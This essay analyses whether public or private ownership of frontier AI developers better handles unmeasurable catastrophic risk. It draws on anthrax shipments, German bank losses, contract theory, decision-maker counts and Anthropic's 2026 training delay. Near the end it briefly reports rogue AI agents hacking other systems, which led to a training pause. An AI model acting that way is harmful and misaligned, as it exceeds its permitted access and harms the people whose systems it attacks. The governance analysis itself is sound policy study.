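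### Anthrax that everyone thought was dead

The US Army's laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah irradiated anthrax spores and sent them to other laboratories as harmless samples. In May 2015 the Department of Defense discovered that some were alive. Congress's audit agency, the GAO, counted 575 live shipments to 194 laboratories and contractors since 2004. The Army reported that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had determined that samples from 17 lots of spores went to all 50 states and nine foreign countries.

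Dugway's staff seem to have believed what they told their customers, so this was probably not a case of private information, even though only Dugway could inspect its own work. Inside Defense reports that investigators thought the staff had followed their procedures correctly. The procedures were faulty, both in the radiation dose and in the test for survivors. Lincoln Daily News adds that scientists generally lacked the knowledge to write good ones, so each of four military laboratories had invented its own. Damaged spores can sometimes repair themselves, and Dugway tested large batches too soon after treating them.

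The Dugway case therefore comes closest to shared ignorance. A private laboratory with the same procedures would have shipped the same live spores, and an owner who checked would have found the staff following the rules.

But nobody knew because nobody had run a good enough test, and finding out would have been easy. When investigators examined the batches still in the laboratory's stock, more than half contained live anthrax, according to U.S. Forces Korea's *Work Vows DoD’s Live Anthrax Incident ‘Will Never Happen Again’* (2015). If half of all batches are live, a reliable test of five chosen at random has a 97% chance of finding at least one. AI developers have no equivalent test for the chance of a catastrophe.

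The laboratory had also shown signs of bad management. An Army inquiry faulted a former commander for deflecting blame and playing down earlier incidents (PBS's *Safety flaws at Army lab led to mistaken shipments of live anthrax*). According to Federal News Network, the inquiry found a "culture of complacency" and recommended that the Army consider disciplining a dozen people, but it could not conclusively link the management lapses to the shipments. An attentive owner might have noticed the complacency and demanded better tests, but could not have learned from the complacency alone that the anthrax was alive.

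### State and private banks in the same crisis

Each of these disasters involved one organisation, so none shows how another kind of owner would have handled the same danger. German banks allow a closer comparison. When the financial crisis began in 2007, large state-owned and private banks were operating under the same regulator, and many banks of both kinds had bought securities backed by American mortgages.

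Many of these securities had excellent credit ratings and usually paid a little more than safe bonds, but they could lose a great deal at once in a crisis. Suppose a bank invests €1 billion in them and earns an extra €5 million a year, but each year there is a 2% chance of a crisis in which it loses €500 million. The expected loss is €10 million a year, twice the extra income. Yet the chance of five years without a crisis is about 90%, so about nine in ten managers who make this bad investment can show five years of higher profits. Their accounts look the same as those of a manager who has found a better investment. A reckless AI developer's record can likewise look good because a rare disaster has not happened yet.

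Sachsen LB, a bank owned by the state of Saxony and local savings banks, shows how a good rating could hide the danger. It set up an investment vehicle called Ormond Quay outside its own balance sheet and financed it almost entirely with debt. *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* (Rocholl, 2012) explains that Moody's gave the vehicle its highest rating because Sachsen LB had promised to supply cash if needed. This promise protected the vehicle's lenders by leaving the bank with the risk. Sachsen LB had about €25 billion of exposure to such vehicles and only €1.4 billion of equity, so a 6% loss on that exposure would have wiped out its equity.

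In *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, Hau and Thum (2009) compared Germany's 29 largest banks, 13 state-owned and 16 private, counting cooperative banks as private. They added up the losses that 25 of the banks reported from January 2007 to September 2008. They also studied the careers of 593 members of the supervisory boards, which appoint and monitor a German company's managers. Each member could score one point on each of 14 criteria: three for education, six for finance experience and five for management experience.

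| | Private banks | State-owned banks |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, as a share of total assets | 0.43% | 1.70% |
| Average loss without the bank IKB | 0.43% | 0.93% |
| Median loss | 0.35% | 0.83% |
| Owners' representatives with financial market experience | 36.7% | 10.1% |
| Owners' representatives with experience of American financial markets | 20.9% | 2.6% |
| Politicians and political appointees among owners' representatives | 5.8% | 48.1% |

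The medians and the averages without IKB are calculated from the paper's figures for each bank. IKB lost 10.2% of its assets and accounts for much of the gap in the averages. It was formally private, but Hau and Thum counted it as state-owned because its largest shareholder was a state bank. Even without IKB, the state-owned banks lost about twice as much as the private banks.

Banks whose boards had more experience in finance lost less. One standard deviation more experience was associated with losses about 37% lower relative to assets. (Hau and Thum give 46%, but that figure treats a difference in logarithms as a percentage.) Education and management experience had no statistically significant link with losses. This suggests that people who knew the markets could have recognised the danger, and that state owners had appointed few of them.

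The data have gaps, however. They end in September 2008 and leave out some losses that the private bank Hypo Real Estate made on a takeover. Of the five banks in the sample that had ceased operations by 2023, three were among those counted as private, according to Hau, Radach and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*

The boards also may not have caused the losses, since a reckless chief executive might have arranged to have a weak board. Hau and Thum therefore predicted each board's competence from two things that a chief executive could hardly influence, state ownership and the share of political appointees, and got similar results. But this method works only if state ownership affected losses only through the board.

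Fischer, Hainz and colleagues (2014), in *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives*, found another way that state guarantees can encourage risk. The Landesbanken, Germany's large regional state banks, had long borrowed cheaply because the state guaranteed their debts. In July 2001, German officials and the European Commission agreed to end the guarantee but let the banks keep issuing guaranteed bonds for four more years. The Landesbanken knew that their future profits would shrink, so they had less to lose by taking risks, and they could still borrow as if they were safe. Sachsen LB issued almost 16 times as many bonds in those four years as in the two years before, according to Rocholl's figures.

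Before the agreement, the Landesbanken's borrowers were no riskier than those of other banks. Afterwards, the Landesbanken lent to riskier borrowers and charged them less interest. The change was largest at the Landesbanken that expected the biggest fall in their credit ratings. The Landesbanken also moved into vehicles like Ormond Quay, and by 2006 seven of them sponsored 8.4% of the world market in the short-term debt that financed such vehicles.

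Hau and Thum had rejected the guarantee as an explanation because the state-owned banks had less debt relative to their equity than the private ones. But that comparison used the banks' balance sheets, which did not include the vehicles. Fischer and colleagues have the stronger argument. The states owned the Landesbanken both before and after 2001, so ownership alone cannot explain why the banks began to take more risk. Ownership still played a part, since a private bank would not have had such a guarantee to lose.

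In the 1997 model, a public manager takes fewer dangerous shortcuts because he keeps less of the gain. The German state banks may have lacked that restraint. They paid their top executives only about 9.5% less than private banks of similar size, and the difference was not statistically significant. But Hau and Thum had no data on bonuses, so they could not tell how much executives at either kind of bank gained from taking risks.

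Private shareholders can also choose directors who don't understand the business. In 2015 the Swiss bank Credit Suisse appointed a pharmaceutical executive as its vice-chairman and put an expert on self-driving cars on its board. The bank ran into a liquidity crisis in 2023. Hau and colleagues found that in 2023 the boards of Germany's public banks still had less financial experience than those of private banks, although a 2009 law requires competent boards. They list many studies from other countries that link competent boards with better results, but accept that such links are not direct evidence of causality.

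A government that owned an AI developer could avoid this weakness by appointing people who understand AI. These appointees would notice more of the dangers that experts can recognise, such as poor security or careless testing. But the bank study gives no reason to think they could also estimate a risk that experts disagree about.

### Why the disasters cannot rank the owners

Nuclear power has a longer record than most dangerous technologies, but still too few disasters to compare public and private owners. Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents with melted cores in 15,080 reactor-years up to the end of 2012. Private companies owned Three Mile Island and Fukushima, and the Soviet state owned Chernobyl. Two to one is the most even split possible with three accidents, so it is no evidence against either kind of owner. The overall rate is also uncertain, because three accidents are compatible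 with anything from one in about 1,700 reactor-years to one in about 24,000.

NASA, Dugway, Fukushima and Boeing are also well-known cases because each had an accident. Suppose 10 state-run and 100 private facilities handle the same danger, and two of each fail. The failure rate is 20% under state ownership and 2% under private ownership, but a list of disasters would include two of each. Comparing owners requires knowing how many handled similar dangers without an accident, and nobody keeps a count that covers every kind of hidden danger.

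Studying only disasters also makes it look as if somebody always knew of the danger. Investigators search for ignored warnings after a disaster, and in a large organisation they will often find some. Warnings that proved needless rarely lead to an inquiry. Benjamin and colleagues classify Fukushima as a known risk but concede that a single accident of its type could have been an extremely rare chance event. The evidence that people knew of the O-ring danger is stronger, because the waivers and the engineers' advice both date from before the launch.

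None of the four cases was purely public or private, except perhaps Dugway. A private contractor made NASA's boosters, and *An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, blames managers at both NASA and the contractor for first overlooking the faulty joint, then failing to fix it and finally accepting the risk. Government regulators approved Boeing's aircraft and supervised TEPCO's reactors. The results might have been better or worse if the private owners had been unregulated or NASA had built its own boosters.

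Finally, everyone involved could learn from these accidents. Benjamin and colleagues studied 19 families of rockets and found that 28% of the first few launches failed, compared with about 7% of launches overall. In the four families they examined more closely, total risk typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers fixed each hidden fault once it caused a failure.

The rockets' early risks seem to have depended on how rushed and how new the designs were. The Soviet Soyuz family, developed under extreme time pressure, began with a total risk about ten times the risk from known causes. For the American Delta, an improved version of an older rocket, the two risks were about equal.

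NASA's repairs to the space shuttle did not prevent later surprises. The redesign after Challenger cut the shuttle's risk by about 40%. NASA later stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the fuel tank, to comply with a workplace safety directive. More foam then broke off and hit the shuttle, and the risk unexpectedly rose by about 80%. In 2003 a piece of foam broke a hole in Columbia's wing. NASA grounded the fleet, studied the wreckage and flew again in 2005. An AI developer could not learn from an accident in this way if the accident caused human extinction.

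## Which differences between owners remain when nobody can measure the risk?

The record of past accidents does not rank public and private owners, and economic theory supports two opposite answers.

One answer is that ignorance makes ownership matter less. The right to decide what contracts leave open is worth little to someone who can't tell a good decision from a bad one. Suppose a safe AI model is worth $100 billion to society, a dangerous one does $20 trillion of harm, and everyone thinks one model in a hundred is dangerous. An owner with a perfect test would release only the safe models, for an average gain of $99 billion across all models. Without a test, he has to treat all models alike. Releasing them would lose an average of $101 billion per model, so he releases none. Any other owner with the same estimate and aims would do the same, and a contract forbidding all releases would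 have the same result.

The opposite answer is that ownership matters more, because the owner decides more when less can be settled by contract in advance. Hart and colleagues illustrate this with foreign policy. If a private company ran the State Department under a contract that set a policy towards each country, the government would have to renegotiate whenever the world changed, for example when Russia renounced communism. The company could charge heavily for each change, whereas the government can simply give new orders to an employee it can replace. Auctioning the contract would make the company pay in advance for the right to make such demands, but Hart and colleagues point out that the company may not be rich enough. A government would face the same bargaining problem with a private frontier developer, since nobody can list in advance what the government might want done about a model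 with unexpected abilities.

The argument that ownership doesn't matter assumes that every possible owner has the same estimate of the risk. Suppose an official thinks that 1% of models are dangerous and a chief executive thinks 0.1% are. The official would release none, while the executive would release them all and expect a gain of about $80 billion from each. The decision changes at about 0.5%, and no available evidence shows whether the true share is higher or lower. Without measurements, control is less useful for applying information and more useful for acting on one's own beliefs. Ownership can then determine whether models are released, even though nobody knows which owner would decide better.

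### Foreseeing payoffs without foreseeing events

The argument that ownership matters more assumes that people cannot write good contracts about events they can't describe. Maskin and Tirole (1999) challenge this in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*. Models of ownership assume that the parties invest rationally, so they must at least be able to attach probabilities to their future payoffs. If they can do that, they can write a contract about the payoffs and fill in the physical details later. Maskin and Tirole call this result the irrelevance theorem.

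Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, gives the example of a research unit that tries to invent something for a customer. Neither side can describe the invention in advance, but both know that a useful one would be worth 100. Under their contract, the researchers will describe a technique once they have one, and the customer can either buy it for 70 or refuse it and pay nothing. No further bargaining is allowed. The customer buys a useful technique, because 100 is more than 70, and refuses a useless one. The researchers therefore have the same reward as if the contract had described the invention. If the two sides can bargain again, however, the customer can refuse a useful technique and then buy it for half its value. Tirole shows that no contract can then promise the researchers more than 50.

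A contract can also depend on facts that both sides know but cannot prove in court. In Hart's version, the manager of a coal mine announces what her coal costs to produce. Suppose it costs 4 and she says 8. The power plant can challenge her by naming 4. She then pays a fine and must say whether she would sell at 6, halfway between 4 and 8. She would make a profit at 6, so she agrees, and this exposes the lie. If her cost had been 8, she would have refused, and the plant would have paid a fine for a false challenge. She foresees this and tells the truth, so the contract gives her the right incentives and nobody needs to own the mine for that purpose.

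Hart and the economist John Moore replied in 1999 that ownership matters again if both sides are risk neutral, no third party can collect the fines, and they can always renegotiate. Hart has since said he is not very comfortable with these assumptions. But he knows of nobody who has used a contract like Maskin and Tirole's, and concludes that people are not fully rational. Maskin and Tirole never claimed that their contracts were practical. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, adds that the parties may still do worse than with a fully detailed contract for other reasons. The theorem shows only that being unable to describe events does not by itself make them do worse.

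Even perfectly rational parties would struggle to use such a contract for frontier AI. The theorem assumes that both sides learn afterwards what they need to know, as the customer does when she recognises a useless technique. If the researchers were selling safeguards against catastrophe, a customer who couldn't tell which ones worked would have to take all of them or none.

The fines would fail too. Suppose a developer says its model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, and an official challenges that estimate with one in a thousand. The matching test would pay the developer to accept full liability, with the payment set so that the deal is profitable only if the risk is low. But unlike the mine's manager, who knows her own cost, the developer can only guess at the risk. A developer that could never pay for a catastrophe would also take the money whatever it believed the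 risk to be.

Maskin and Tirole also assume that both parties start with the same probabilities. They call this a strong assumption and conjecture that the theorem holds without it. Even if they are right, each party would still need probabilities of its own. Giving unforeseen events a probability of zero does not solve the problem. Dekel et al. (1998) point out that people who did so would see no harm in leaving those events out of a contract, and therefore no advantage in signing a short one. They would also see no advantage in keeping control, because people want control when they suspect that something will come up but can't say what.

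The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect that a contract could replace ownership of a frontier developer. Maskin and Tirole also argue that authority can matter even when contracts are complete, if at least one party responds little to money. Nobody can then pay that party to decide differently, so it matters who has the final say. A founder who believes in a mission, or a president, may well respond little to money.

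### Acting on suspicion

Even when nobody can measure the risk, an owner has the advantage of being able to act on suspicion, without proof. Hart and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which a government sells its nuclear weapons to a company and signs a contract about their use if the country comes under threat. In an emergency, the company could withhold the weapons until the government paid a huge sum, or even threaten the country with them. A general could try the same thing if the weapons stayed public, and generals do sometimes stage coups. But the government could dismiss a general as soon as it suspected him, whereas it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract before acting against the company, and by then it might be too late.

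Suppose that stopping an AI project costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 trillion of harm if the project is dangerous. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 10,000. A court in a contract case normally asks whether a breach is more likely than not, so a suspicion worth acting on could be thousands of times too weak to win the case. An owner can act on that suspicion anyway, but officials who can't tell whether the chance of danger is above or below 1 in 10,000 may stop far too many projects or far too few.

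A government can also get this power without owning anything. Hart and colleagues treat the right to run a prison for a fixed period as equivalent to owning it for that period, and a law can give officials the right to stop a developer that belongs to someone else. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how such a law could develop. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs. Later they would have to submit a structured argument that a run was acceptably safe, and eventually they might need approval in advance, as for a rocket launch. A run would not go ahead unless regulators were satisfied that the risk was low enough.

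Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, accepts a power of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants the government to be able to block both releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk, but through "a well-defined administrative process" that prevents arbitrary decisions. Lifland (2026), who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the power in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so weak. Lifland still prefers giving the government this power to trusting companies to weigh their own risks.

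The main difference that remains is how much procedure a government must follow before it can act. It can usually replace the head of its own laboratory without proving anything, but a regulator has to follow a procedure that the company can challenge in court. The law could narrow this gap by letting officials stop a project at once and justify the decision afterwards.

Control can also change hands automatically. Hart describes venture capital contracts that give the investor control of the board if a start-up's earnings fall below an agreed level. A licence could similarly give the state control over a developer's releases once one of its models completes a specified hacking test. This would work for dangers whose signs a court can check. An owner would still be quicker to respond to a danger that nobody thought to name, if the owner noticed it and wanted to act. NASA's senior officials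 had the authority to stop the Challenger launch but did not know enough to use it.

### One decider or several

The number of decision-makers matters as well as who they are, because anyone who can stop a project can also let it go ahead. Suppose five developers consider the same dangerous design, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that all five refuse, and so a 41% chance that at least one proceeds. That chance is 10% with a single decision-maker, or with five developers who always make the same mistake.

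The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, even if they all mean well. The philosophers suggest that members defer to the group, for example by following a majority vote.

Stopping safe work is also a mistake, and a rule that prevents one error can cause the other. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, 1986) compares organisations where any one person can approve a project with organisations where several people must all approve it. The first arrangement lets through more projects, both good and bad. The table applies this comparison to the five developers. It assumes that each has an 80% chance of approving a safe design, that the regulator is as accurate as a developer, and that everyone's errors are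 independent.

| Who has to approve | Chance that a dangerous design goes ahead | Chance that a safe design goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A single decider | 10% | 80% |
| Any one of five developers | 41% | Almost 100% |
| All five developers | 0.001% | 33% |
| A majority of the five | 0.9% | 94% |
| Any one of the five, and a regulator | 4% | 80% |
| A state owner and a separate regulator | 1% | 64% |

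A majority of five is better than a single decider at both stopping dangerous designs and allowing safe ones. A government that merged five developers and left the decision to one office would therefore lose four useful opinions. Five private developers under one regulator also do better than a state owner who decides alone, because a dangerous design has to pass two checks and a safe one almost always finds a developer willing to propose it.

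Without a regulator or a vote, whether one decider is better than five depends on the risk. If 1% of designs are dangerous, one decider is better when the harm from a catastrophe is more than about 64 times the benefit of a safe design. If 0.1% are dangerous, the threshold is about 645 times. In the example at the start of this section, the harm is 200 times the benefit, so the official who believes 1% of designs are dangerous should want one decider, and the executive who believes 0.1% are dangerous should want five.

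Real developers' errors are partly correlated because they use similar methods and read the same research. If the five developers make a common judgment half the time and independent ones otherwise, the chance that at least one of them proceeds with a dangerous design is about 25%. Ignorance could raise or lower this figure. If every developer lacks the same crucial fact, they will tend to make the same mistake, and merging them would change little. But if each relies on its own optimism or pessimism in place of the missing fact, their judgments will differ widely and the most optimistic will proceed first.

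A single decider does not require state ownership, because a regulator can overrule developers it doesn't own. State ownership doesn't guarantee a single decider either. If a state bought one of five developers, there would still be five deciders, and if it bought all five, it could still let them compete.

No national government controls foreign developers. If three remain abroad, merging five domestic developers into one lowers the chance that at least one developer proceeds with the dangerous design from 57% to 34%, still well above the 10% chance with a single developer. Belfield proposes reducing the number of independent decision-makers through a joint project of the United States and its allies. An international agency would certify each country's regulation, and countries without certified regulation could not import advanced chips. Belfield expects such institutions to take years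 or decades to build.

Rivalry with China also limits how long one country can hold back. Amodei rejects a full stop partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. An American state developer would face the same choice as a private one.

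### Who has to prove it, and who may speak

When nobody can measure a danger, whoever has to prove their case will usually lose. A developer that must prove its model safe can't release it, while a government can't stop a release if it must first prove the model dangerous. Private companies may normally do whatever the law does not forbid, so without a licensing law the burden of proof is on the government. A state owner can stop or continue its own project without proving anything to anyone.

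Belfield's proposal would move the burden of showing that a model is safe to the developer, whether the developer is publicly or privately owned. Operators of nuclear power plants already have to argue that their plants are safe in documents called safety cases. But no frontier developer can show that the chance of a catastrophe is below a given figure, so a strict regulator would refuse every model, and a lenient one would approve whichever developer wrote the most convincing documents.

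Lifland opposes relying on safety cases to slow AI down at present and prefers a cap on the computing power that developers use for AI research. An inspector can check such a cap without knowing how dangerous any model is. The same is true of Amodei's proposed waiting period, which would bar developers, for the first 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A law could apply either rule to both public and private developers.

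Inspectors can miss a breach that employees know about, so it matters whether employees can safely report it. Private owners can discourage them from doing so. ESMOR, the company whose guards fled a riot in New Jersey, had told them not to share information with the immigration officials who worked on the premises. It also encouraged the immigration service to reassign an officer who had complained about the facility several months before the riot.

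State employees whose work is secret may have more to fear from speaking out than private employees do. Someone who breaks a confidentiality agreement after leaving a private developer risks a lawsuit, whereas someone who reveals classified work can go to prison. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, mentions a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, quit the industry in 2026, and said that people building AI privately believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The public can learn from such warnings what insiders think, even though insiders have no measurements either. But secrecy depends on the work as well as the owner, because a private contractor can also do classified work. A law protecting people who report dangers could cover both kinds of owner.

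Outsiders with inside access could speak up in place of employees. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as its staff, and Anthropic has begun to do this voluntarily. Amodei compares these evaluators to bank regulators. The political scientist Dave Karpf objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that bank regulators have an effect only because government penalties back them up. An evaluator without that backing can warn people about a project but cannot stop it.

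### Anthropic's delay

In November 2026, Anthropic showed that a private owner can also hold back without measuring the risk. It delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to secure its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable.

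Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had already paused some training by early September, after rogue AI agents hacked other systems. The November delay came about because Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required better security and alignment than it had at the time. No incident prompted that delay, and no risk estimate had crossed a set limit. As the owner, Anthropic didn't have to prove to anyone that these improvements were needed.

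A private manager in the 1997 model would not have done this, because he ignores any harm that falls on others. Amodei gives one reason a real company might. He says that many recruits choose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that competitors take an interest in those practices once they lose candidates over them. Karpf doubts that the company's self-interest and its moral concerns can ever align. He notes that Amodei's worries led him to call for slower progress in September, but not to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation.

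Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. If the company kept to its 14-day wait as AI took over more of the research, this would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

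Both Amodei and Lifland could be right, since a six-week delay may erase a large part of a company's lead without changing much for the world. The forecast also covers only when dangerous capabilities will arrive. If the extra security work prevents someone from stealing the model, the delay could be worth far more than three days. Nobody can calculate how much more, because that would require knowing how likely a theft was and what the thief would have done.

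The delay applies to only one developer. In the example with five independent developers, the chance that somebody proceeds with a dangerous design falls from 41% to 34% if one holds back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Downes (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation Anthropic thought was missing. Fudan University describes Anthropic's proposed pause as conditional on laboratories in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together.

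A government that owned Anthropic could have ordered the same six-week delay, with the same small effect on competitors. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if necessary, but he or a successor could also end it early, as a new minister could at a state laboratory. A law requiring the delay would be harder to reverse and could apply to every developer in the country.
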